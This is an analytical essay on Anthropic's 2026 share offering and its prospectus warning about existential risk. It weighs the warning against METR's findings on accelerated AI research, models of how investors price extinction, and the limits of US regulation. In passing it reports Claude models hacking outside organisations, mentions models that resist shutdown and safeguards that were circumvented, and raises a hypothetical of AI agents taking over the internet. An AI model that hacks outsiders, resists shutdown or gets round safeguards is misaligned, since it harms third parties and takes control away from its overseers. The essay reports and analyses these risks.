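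In a later post, Newport also offered an explanation that fits badly with the claim that the warning is marketing. He guessed that the companies' behaviour owes a lot to a Silicon Valley ideology of salvation through technology, in which superintelligent AI will either heal the world or destroy it. People who believe this are not pretending to be afraid, so if Newport is right, the warning could be sincere. He still thinks they are mistaken, because he doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own.

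### Mowshowitz's reading

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the danger is real and that Anthropic played it down. Besides complaining about the passive voice, he found that the filing treats alignment problems mostly as "prosaic", meaning roughly ordinary engineering faults that the company can expect to fix as it goes along. He thinks Anthropic even understated its willingness to pay real costs for safety, a willingness that shareholders might not like. On his reading, the company wanted to seem normal and still get credit for a grand mission.

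The warning focuses narrowly on business because a prospectus is written for investors, but the rule on risk factors did not require Anthropic to leave out whose concerns it was reporting. Mowshowitz's summary is still a little too sweeping, because the passage on page 186 about misaligned systems corrupting institutions describes something worse than a product fault.

Whether "prosaic" plays down the danger depends on how hard alignment is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), published the day before his reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz wrote that the company looks very good to anyone who thinks the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods. He thinks they are much harder than that, which makes the outlook grim for everyone. The tone of the prospectus may simply reflect Amodei's view, since he has long treated AI safety as an engineering subject. In 2016, five years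 before Anthropic existed, he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned a vague worry about accidents into a list of research problems for people who build machine-learning systems.

Anthropic more clearly played something down in a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. It wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show that the model had bad goals. It later walked the letter back. In October, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the letter in a list of complaints about the company, and Amodei accepted in a public reply that Anthropic could have handled it better.

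### A warning that promises nothing

Another fair objection is that the warning commits Anthropic to nothing. The company told investors that AI might threaten humanity, but did not say it would stop or even slow down if the threat grew. Mowshowitz found that the only step Anthropic would take without its competitors was to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

A promise in the risk factors would be unusual, because breaking it would give shareholders a new reason to sue. Anthropic made its promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy instead. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version, which Calvin describes as abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as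 necessary for flexibility. The third version also committed the company to publish regular risk reports.

The change is one of the main charges in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on 18 November, the day Anthropic's registration took effect. Its signatories accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it weakened its pledges and lobbied for rules that suited it. They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement, as it had the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Amodei signed. Six days after the new statement appeared, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that it had more than 1,000 signatories.

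The signatories include both Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligent AI to be disastrous, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Both could sign because the text leaves open whether the danger is real. The signatories accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy, a charge that holds either way. Their charge is easier to support than Newport's, because anyone can see that the policy changed without guessing what Anthropic's leaders privately think. But their claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is unfair, because the company published the new version.

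Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers also accuse Anthropic of warning about AI building better AI while pitching it to investors as a core advantage. Mowshowitz also describes this kind of self-improvement as the core of the business plan in the prospectus. In this case, the feared capability is also the selling point, as Newport's mechanism requires.

Anthropic would accept, at least in part, that safety helps it sell. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wants a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and others have to compete with it on safety. Because this strategy relies on gaining commercially from a reputation for safety, that gain alone is poor evidence of insincerity. But the strategy also gives Anthropic a standing excuse to remain among the leading AI developers.

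### What Anthropic's people say elsewhere

The prospectus's sentence about existential risk contains no date or probability and isn't attributed to anyone by name. Amodei's essays are far more personal. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he wrote that he believed humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", and that it was deeply unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to survive the test. Newport objects to this sense of inevitability because he sees AI as a set of tools that companies choose to build and sell. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down. According to Ortutay, he also warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet.

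Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, went further. In September he put the chance that AI kills humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, as The Straits Times noted alongside its report on the draft prospectus. This was only his personal estimate, but he is responsible for the company's work on the problem, so "concerns have been raised" understates the worry inside the company.

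Amodei has sometimes been vague outside the prospectus too. Soares, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), describes a September interview in which the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject, and the closest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Few people would describe a risk of 10% to 25% that way. The share sale was already under way, so he may have been following legal advice, but by then other people at the company were giving blunter answers.

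The risk reports are a better comparison than interviews, because Anthropic writes them at length and on a schedule. The August report covers February to July and is 186 pages long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, describes how the company raised its rating for two of four kinds of danger, though none above "low". The risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings went up from "very low" to "low". These ratings are compatible with a warning about extinction, because they concern models Anthropic had already built, while the prospectus and Hubinger's estimate are about what may come later.

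Anthropic also disclosed in August that a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The gap affected its protection against chemical and biological weapons. Marketing is a poor explanation for this disclosure because, while a model that resists shutdown may sound powerful, an unnoticed gap only makes the company look careless. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that some of the new information was alarming and that Anthropic did not have to reveal it. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected the company to admit to all of them. He added that his praise assumed the company was not leaving out the worst.

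### METR's findings

Outsiders can rarely test that assumption. METR has come closest. In May, it reviewed the February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger from automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

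In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is the threshold in its safety policy. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR internal data, interviews with researchers and a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

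The public sentence was accurate about that indicator, since 1.97 is less than two. But the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. It also thought that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

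METR published its own estimate the same day. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already. He adds that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up, which makes it less likely that they saw one because they were looking for it.

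Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable safety argument for anyone who thinks the race is already too fast. But a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would say the same thing and would probably make much the same cuts.

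The August report counts against the marketing theory. Anthropic had already submitted its draft prospectus to the SEC, and reporting that AI had doubled the speed of its research would have made its technology look more powerful, in the way Newport describes. The company published the more modest version instead. But it had another reason to do so, because reporting a doubling would have meant announcing that it had reached its own threshold.

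The findings give Mowshowitz's complaint better support. Anthropic told investors that it might notice such an acceleration only in hindsight, but more than two months earlier it had privately told an outside evaluator that it had plausibly already passed that threshold. This is the clearest documented case of investors getting a milder account than the evaluator did. The amendment of 10 November corrected the disclosure before anyone bought shares in the offering.

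### Belief and salesmanship

Anthropic's defenders point out that these fears predate the share sale. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the programmer Sean Goedecke notes that AI researchers have been writing about the danger since the mid-2000s. Nolan reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and that the new company had a safety team before it had a product. When the journalist Kevin Roose visited the company in 2023, "dread was a dominant theme", according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

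This is good evidence that the founders did not invent their fears for the offering. It is weaker evidence that money had no influence on how they expressed them, because Anthropic was raising private capital from its first year. According to State of AI, talking about existential risk set Anthropic apart from competitors for five years and had unusually few drawbacks, until the company had to discuss it in a document that its directors signed and could be sued over.

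That liability gives readers reason to trust statements of fact in a prospectus, such as the descriptions of the break-ins. It gives them much less reason to think the directors share the concerns in the sentence about humanity, which only reports what other people fear.

Actions that hurt a company commercially are harder to fake than warnings. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed some that he said had hurt Anthropic, including its support for a California AI safety law, strict filters on questions about biology, its refusal to sell to companies based in China and its delay in releasing a powerful model, Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. Calvin cited $500 billion of computing deals and heavy spending on speeding up AI research as evidence against the company's sincerity,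 but Amodei called these ordinary business.

Even a sacrifice can work as publicity. Newport observes that the Mythos delay strengthened Anthropic's brand as a safety-conscious company, and wonders why it could not have added in April the guardrails it used when it released a version in June. The most telling sacrifices would be ones that customers never see, or that cost far more than good publicity could earn back. Pausing a model that competitors were about to match would be one example, and Anthropic had promised something close to that in its 2023 policy.

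Internal documents would be better evidence still. If Anthropic exaggerates the danger to sell itself, its private assessments should describe less danger than its public ones. METR could compare the two on only one point, the speed of research rather than the chance of extinction, and there the private assessment was more worrying. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full METR report and backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena the company. Internal messages about how to word the risk factors might settle more than further argument about the published wording.

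They might also show that different people wanted the same sentence for different reasons. A lawyer could want it as protection against lawsuits, a researcher because it is true, and an executive because it suits a company known for caution. None of them would have to deceive the others, and the sentence would have the same effect on investors whoever had suggested it.

The effect Newport describes does not depend on motive either. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". If talk of danger makes a product look powerful, his remark should also help sell Anthropic's shares, though nobody supposes he made it for that reason.

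## Whether investors can judge and price a risk to everyone

The people who bought Anthropic's shares in November had to decide how seriously to take its warning. The case for disclosure assumes that investors who learn of a danger will pay less for the shares or not buy them, and that fear of a lower price will make the company more careful. Whether this can work for AI depends largely on how much a disaster would destroy.

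### From one company's ruin to everyone's

An accident caused by one of Anthropic's models might ruin the company while the rest of the economy carries on. Investors have plenty of practice with this kind of risk. BP's shares lost more than half their value in about two months after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, while people who had invested elsewhere lost little. Anyone who expects such an accident at Anthropic can buy another company's shares, and if enough people do so, Anthropic's share price falls.

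Some evidence suggests that investors already treat companies differently over the risks of AI. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, compared companies with good and bad ratings for managing environmental, social and governance risks. In the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the badly rated companies' shares did 4 percentage points worse, after allowing for how much AI might raise each company's productivity. The difference came mainly from the social ratings, especially for data privacy and security. Customers and regulators can make a company pay for such failures, so investors have a financial reason to care about them.

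A worse catastrophe might kill a great many people and wreck whole industries but leave stock markets working. Investors came close to facing one in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, cite one study which found that shares of companies with headquarters more exposed to the missiles in Cuba fell further than others, and another which concluded that markets put only a very small chance on nuclear war. Investors could apparently tell which places were in more danger, but it is much harder to know whether they judged the overall danger correctly, because the absence of a war is consistent with almost any probability.

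Fear of an upheaval caused by AI could even raise the share prices of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, describes a model in which a sudden leap in AI shifts income from ordinary households to the owners of AI. A household that fears this can buy AI shares as insurance. If such a leap has a 1% chance of happening each year and never causes extinction, AI shares in the model trade at 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares at 13.3 times. If one leap in five ends in extinction, the figures drop to 20.5 and 12.0, because extinction removes some of the futures in which AI shares would have paid most. AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, warns in a preface that one of its later results is wrong as stated. The numbers are therefore only an illustration, but the basic idea is sound, so a high price for Anthropic's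 shares does not prove that buyers feel safe.

If humans went extinct, there would be no market in which to sell an investment and no owner to receive the money. As Chow and colleagues put it, shares and bonds would both return −100%.

### A yearly chance that payments stop

A simple formula shows how much a danger should lower the price of a share. Suppose that a company pays its owners a sum of money each year, that the sum grows at a steady rate, and that every year brings the same chance that payments stop for good. Then:

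value = payout / (r − g + h)

Here r is the yearly return that buyers require, g is the growth rate of the payout, and h is the yearly chance that payments end. If r is 10%, g is 6% and h is zero, the share is worth 1 / 0.04, or 25 times the yearly payout. If h rises to 1%, the share is worth 1 / 0.05, or 20 times. If a fair price for Anthropic were $1.5 trillion with h at zero, it would be $1.2 trillion with h at 1%.

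The $300 billion difference is far larger than the $15 billion that a 1% chance of ruin cost in the earlier example about materiality, because that chance came only once and this one recurs every year. A 1% annual risk is also close to what some people at Anthropic believe. Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing humanity within a decade works out to a little over 1% a year. If the danger ended after ten years, however, the share would still be worth about 23 times its payout, only 8% less than with no danger.

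Buyers also have to guess r and g, and a mistake of one percentage point in either matters as much as overlooking a 1% yearly chance of ruin. Nobody knows Anthropic's long-term growth rate that precisely. One buyer might expect 6% growth and no danger, and another might expect 7% growth and a 1% yearly chance of ruin. Both would pay 25 times the payout, so an outsider could not tell from the price alone whether a buyer expected any danger.

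Chow and colleagues give further reasons why share prices are a poor guide to what investors expect from AI. A company that builds very powerful AI might not keep the profits, since it could have promised to give them away or the government could take them. Faster economic growth would also raise interest rates, which would make distant profits worth less today. Finally, the most important developers might not be publicly listed. Anthropic's listing removes this last problem for Anthropic, but not the others.

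Investors also need evidence to estimate h. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires because many houses burn down every year. Anthropic's account of its models breaking into other organisations' systems gives investors some evidence about smaller accidents. For extinction they have only arguments and expert opinion, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the speed of its research. Large investors can hire AI specialists, but the specialists disagree with each other.

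### Why extinction does not favour another share

Even an investor who knew the true chance of extinction would have little use for it in choosing between companies. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, show this by comparing two investments that pay out on the same date. The chance of extinction before that date lowers both prices in the same proportion, so the ratio between them doesn't change.

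Suppose a bond due in ten years costs $70 and a riskier investment that pays on the same day costs $40. If investors come to believe humanity has a 10% chance of dying out before then, and change none of their other expectations, the prices fall to $63 and $36. The bond still costs 1.75 times as much. A buyer gains nothing by switching between them, because extinction would destroy the value of both.

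This result applies only to payments on the same date. A yearly chance of extinction takes more value from investments whose payments lie far in the future. In the formula, a fast-growing company loses a fifth of its value when h rises from 0 to 1%, while a company whose payout grows at only 2% falls from 12.5 times its payout to 11.1, a loss of about a ninth. Someone who thought other investors had overlooked the danger might therefore prefer shares that pay out early. But the same reasoning applies to every company with distant profits, including those unrelated to AI, and it is a better reason to spend the money now than to choose different shares.

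Almost no single investor can make extinction less likely by refusing to buy Anthropic's shares. Investors asked for seven times as many shares as were on offer, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Anthropic首日盘后股价回吐约5% 亚洲AI股现恐慌抛售* (2026), a report on the first day's trading. If one of them had withdrawn in protest, the banks would have given the shares to someone else, and Anthropic would have had the same money and trained the same models. Some people will refuse anyway because they do not want to profit from something they think is wrong, which is a good moral reason to refuse.

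### People who own no shares

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. A factory's owners and customers, for example, settle on a price without counting the damage its smoke does to the neighbours' lungs. With AI, everyone on Earth is in the neighbours' position. As Direct Message News put it, "Nobody can buy out of the downside."

A rough calculation shows how far the harm to everyone could exceed the investor's own share of it. Assume, for illustration, that the whole $81.3 billion offering raised the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, and that no other money would have replaced it. Someone who bought 100 shares for $8,300 supplied about one ten-millionth of the total, and so added about one in a billion to the chance of extinction. American estimates put the value of a statistical life at about $10 million, based on what people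 will pay to avoid small risks of death, so the buyer's own extra risk was worth about one cent. But about eight billion people bear that same extra risk, so the expected number of deaths is about eight.

The one percentage point is invented, and the true figure could be much smaller, or even negative if Anthropic used the money to make AI safer. Even a well-informed buyer who cared only about staying alive would have almost no reason to give up a good investment, so the gap between one cent and eight lives does not depend on selfishness or ignorance.

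Andrew Leigh, an economist in the Australian government, made a more general version of the argument in a lecture that the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He describes survival as a missing market. Most of the people with a stake in it have not been born, so they cannot vote, sue or pay anyone to be careful. A country that makes AI safer also protects every other country, which tempts each government to leave the cost to others. Companies profit from making AI more capable, while much of the benefit of making it safer goes to their rivals and later generations.

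Limited liability widens the gap because shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but nobody can make them pay for damage beyond that. Suppose a $1.5 trillion company can earn an extra $50 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the release is bad for society. But if the disaster happens, shareholders lose only their $1.5 trillion, and other people bear the rest of the damage. The shareholders' expected loss is therefore $15 billion, so they gain $35 billion on average from the release.

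A share can therefore be worth buying even when society should stop the work that gives it value. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks when a society that cares about everyone's welfare should accept a risk of extinction in return for faster growth. He puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about six times what an average person consumes in a year. In his simplest model, society should keep using AI as long as:

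yearly chance of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ growth from AI

Jones assumes that AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year. If the yearly chance of extinction is 1%, the left side is 6% and society should continue for a while. If the chance is 2%, the left side is 12% and society should stop at once. Under the share-price formula, the same 2% only lowers the value of the share from 25 times the payout to about 17, and investors would still compete to buy it.

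How long society should keep running the AI in the 1% case depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If this happens slowly, Jones finds that society should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it happens somewhat faster, society should stop after about four and a half years, after a 4% chance of extinction in total. Jones says he made up the yearly risks to show how the trade-off works. But his results vary so much with people's attitudes that it matters whose attitudes count. The buyers of Anthropic's shares are, on average, much richer than the rest of the world, and poor people in his model are more willing to risk extinction for higher living standards. A share sale does not measure either group's preferences about extinction.

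Later work suggests that most people would pay a lot to reduce the danger. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to an average American, which is more than annual US GDP per person. In most of the cases it considers, spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk is worthwhile, even ignoring any benefit to future generations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) similarly concludes that society is spending far too little on AI safety.

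Competition can make companies take risks that are bad even for their owners. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Once the market is large enough, the companies race even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds. A share sale on Anthropic's scale puts more money into such a race. In the model, extra money per company speeds up the race but can raise or lower the chance of doom, depending on the size of the market.

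### What bond prices reveal

The prospect of extinction gives people a reason to save less, though not a reason to choose one share over another. There is evidence that people respond this way to their own life expectancy. Chow and colleagues cite a study of Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that shortens life, in which people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. If investors generally expected extinction, they would want to spend their money while they could, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings. In the simplest version of the theory, a 1% yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to interest rates.

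So far, bond markets have moved the other way. Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields, the returns that buyers earn, fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. In a simple model, an average release had the same effect as a fall of about 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome.

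Yields may have fallen because investors think each new model makes extinction less likely, but also because they think an extremely good outcome is less likely. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), an earlier version of the study, shows that "doom" and "bliss" have the same effect on prices. People who expect AI to make everyone so rich that money no longer matters have as little reason to save as people who expect to die. Yields could also have fallen because investors expect slower growth, because AI is moving wealth to people who save a larger share of it, or because AI has improved the government's finances.

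Economists also disagree about how much the theory can explain. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not a single thing, so faster growth need not raise interest rates much. Chow and colleagues accept part of this. If AI keeps inventing new things to buy, people may keep wanting more money however rich they become. Growth would then affect interest rates less, but the risk of extinction would affect them as much as before.

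The bond market is one of the largest and busiest in the world, yet its prices have not given investors a clear estimate of the danger. A single company's share price is very unlikely to give them a better one, because it also depends on sales, costs and competitors.

Even if investors came to fear extinction, their fear might make them less willing to pay to prevent it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that people who expect the world to end care less about the future, including the future benefits of preventing the disaster. Someone who is sure that humanity will be gone in twenty years has less reason to pay for research that takes thirty.

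### Whether investors use risk factors

None of this would matter much if investors ignored risk factors, as many people suspect they do. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald (2017) studied downloads from the SEC's public database and, after removing automated requests, found that investors requested the average company's annual report only about 28 times on the day of filing and the day after.

A few careful readers can still move a price, however. John Campbell and colleagues (2014) counted words about different kinds of risk in annual reports from the first years after the SEC required them to include risk factors. Companies that faced greater risks wrote more about them, and wrote most about the kinds they were most exposed to. Investors appeared to use the information, since longer discussions of risk were followed by larger swings in the share price. The reports also narrowed the gap between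 what well-informed and poorly informed shareholders knew.

Detail seems to matter more than length. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu (2016) measured how specific risk factors were by the share of words that were names of people, places or organisations, dates, percentages or sums of money. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk factors, and analysts were better at judging those companies' risks. Similarly, Kathleen Hanley and Gerard Hoberg (2010) found that when a prospectus contained more information particular to the company, the offer price tended to be closer to the price at which the shares later traded.

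Anthropic's sentence about existential risk contains no name, place, date or number, so it would score zero on the measure that Hope, Hu and Lu used. The company's descriptions of its models' break-ins, its computing contracts and its losses would score much higher, and investors probably learned more from them.

Investors can also be slow to react to what companies disclose. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, compared companies' reports with their own earlier ones over two decades. When a company made large changes to its wording, its share price hardly moved at first, but its shares tended to do badly over the following months. Most investors had not compared the two reports, although anyone could have. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative about later returns. In the strongest result, betting against the companies that had changed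 their text and buying those that had not would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than the usual measures of risk could explain.

The comparison has become harder as reports have grown. Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that the typical annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013, largely because of new rules, including the one on risk factors. Repetition also increased, as did boilerplate, standard wording that could apply to almost any company. Anne Beatty, Lin Cheng and Haiwen Zhang (2019) found that share prices reacted less to risk factors about financing shortages after the 2008 financial crisis than before. One likely reason is that fear of lawsuits had led companies to include such warnings whether or not they faced much danger.

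Warnings about AI may be going the same way. Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 American companies. In 2020, 4% of companies mentioned a risk from AI, and by 2024 more than 43% did. Lawsuits and competition were the most common subjects, and many of the passages were generic or did not explain what the company was doing about the risk. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that the share of large companies in the S&P 500 index warning about AI rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. When so many large companies warn about AI, a warning alone no longer helps investors tell them apart.

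These studies mostly cover ordinary business risks in annual reports, and they measure success by share prices and analysts' forecasts. They give good reason to think investors can use specific information about an accident that would ruin Anthropic. They do not test whether investors can use a warning about everyone's death, and it is hard to see how a study of share prices could.

### The offering on 19 November

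Anthropic's shares sold very well. The final price was $83 a share, above the range of $70 to $78 that the company had given investors (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*). Direct Message News calculates from the SEC filing that investors bought 980 million shares at that price, for $81.3 billion. Lianhe Zaobao gives a total of $107.3 billion, which matches the offering plus the $26 billion of shares that suppliers and backers bought privately. Japanese investors asked for $9.4 billion of shares and received $3 billion.

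Trading opened at $111.50, and at one point the price was 39% above the offer price. The price closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer. The Nasdaq index fell by more than 2.2% that day, and Stan reports that American share indexes fell to their lowest level in seven months. Anthropic's shares lost about 5% in after-hours trading, and the next day investors in Asia sold shares in AI companies heavily. Taiwan's main index fell by more than 6%.

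Zhang Ruixiong (2026), in *万亿估值之下，Anthropic上市的四重回响* ("Four echoes of Anthropic's listing at a trillion-dollar valuation"), calls the sale the capital market's first public vote on the business model of the leading AI laboratories. That description is reasonable as long as the vote is not also taken as a verdict on the warning. Zhang thinks the listing neither proved nor disproved that AI shares are in a bubble, and that the next few quarters will reveal more, including what Anthropic does when profit and safety conflict.

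The first-day gain of 17% was ordinary. American offerings have risen by about 19% on average on their first day since 1980, according to figures kept by the finance professor Jay Ritter. Banks usually set the offer price somewhat low, partly to ensure that all the shares sell. A popular offering with no warning of existential risk in its prospectus might be expected to rise by about as much.

Measuring the warning's effect on the price would require knowing what the same shares would have sold for without it. Anthropic's shares had no public market when Reuters reported the phrase in September, so nobody can compare the price before and after. Amodei had also been talking about the danger for years, and buyers who took him seriously had probably allowed for it already. The price fell by 13% between the opening trade and the close, with no news about extinction to explain it. That is more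 than the 8% that a 1% yearly danger lasting ten years would take off the price in the earlier example, so ordinary movements in a single day could easily hide the warning's effect.

The buyers' motives also varied, though all of them paid $83. Some planned to sell within hours, some thought the danger was nonsense, and others may have thought it was real but bought anyway because they expected to face the consequences whether or not they owned the shares.

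### Insurers, funds, boards and courts

Supporters of disclosure can reply that it was never meant to rely on small investors alone. A warning in a prospectus also reaches insurers, large funds, directors and lawyers, who have more influence over a company than someone with 100 shares.

The best evidence for this reply comes from coal and metal mines. Since 2010, US law has required listed companies that own mines to include the mines' safety records in their reports to investors. The records were already on a government website, so the law made no new information public. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared mines owned by these companies with mines whose owners did not have to report to the SEC. After the change, safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the listed companies' mines relative to the others. Miners benefited from a disclosure written for shareholders, probably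 because it brought the records to the attention of people who could put pressure on managers.

Mining companies report counts of violations and deaths, which readers can compare with last year's counts or another company's. A general sentence about existential risk includes no number that a company could try to reduce. Anthropic could report similar counts of break-ins, circumvented safeguards and models that resist shutdown, and the mining study suggests that this would help.

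Insurers can charge careless companies more, or refuse to cover them until they improve. This works for accidents that an insurer can afford to pay for. Anthropic has warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry, and no insurer could pay a claim for extinction. In late 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. If insurers don't cover the largest risks, they have no reason to monitor them.

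Large funds have a better reason to act than small buyers because they own shares in almost every company. Suppose a pension fund keeps 1% of its money in Anthropic and the rest in other companies. A risky new model would raise Anthropic's value by 10% but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that cuts the value of everything by 30%. The fund's expected gain is 0.1% of its portfolio and its expected loss is 0.3%, so it should oppose the model on financial grounds alone. The argument also holds for extinction, since a fund that can change what the company does can lower h for its whole portfolio.

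But the fund has to be able to change it, and outside shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders on most matters. Mark Levine asked for a pause on behalf of New York City's pension funds, but the offering went ahead. Other large investors have profited from the company and may not want to interfere. Lianhe Zaobao's headlines from the same week report that GIC, which manages part of Singapore's national reserves, had made an estimated $10 billion on its stake and would continue to invest. Singaporeans therefore have a financial interest in Anthropic.

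Directors are closer to the company's decisions than investors are. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and Delaware's courts expect a board to monitor the risks that matter most to the business. In 2019 the state's supreme court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, for allegedly having no system to oversee food safety. Anthropic's board could hardly claim to be unaware of catastrophic risk after the company's prospectus warned of it. But a board can meet its duty to monitor a risk by making a good-faith effort, without eliminating the risk.

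As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also consider people other than its shareholders, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. In a listed company, they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the opening bell, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its AI systems were safe, according to Direct Message News. Shareholders may object if keeping that promise costs them money, and members of the public who own no shares could not sue under this law if the company broke it.

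Lawsuits by investors come after the harm, and the money goes to people who bought shares. The threat of a lawsuit can still influence a company beforehand, because its directors and banks want to avoid one. But a company that describes the danger accurately and continues its work has much less to fear from these lawsuits.

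## Which authorities could act on the danger itself

As of December 2026, the US Congress had given no federal agency a general power to refuse permission to train or release an AI model because it was dangerous. The SEC cannot judge the merits of an offering. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives its customers about safety, and other officials can test a model if its developer agrees. In June the Commerce Department temporarily forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, but it had to use export controls to do so. The European Union has a stronger power, which it has held only since August.

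### Tests that developers can decline

In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government, but the order did not give officials the power to reject a model. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (AFP report in Aletihad, 2026).

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for frontier models. Developers who join give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model with hidden aims but weak cyberattack abilities would therefore not be covered. Under section 3(c),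 nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, also tests models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with its predecessor in 2024, and earlier this year the center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. The center's staff can tell a company that a model is dangerous, but the company may release it anyway.

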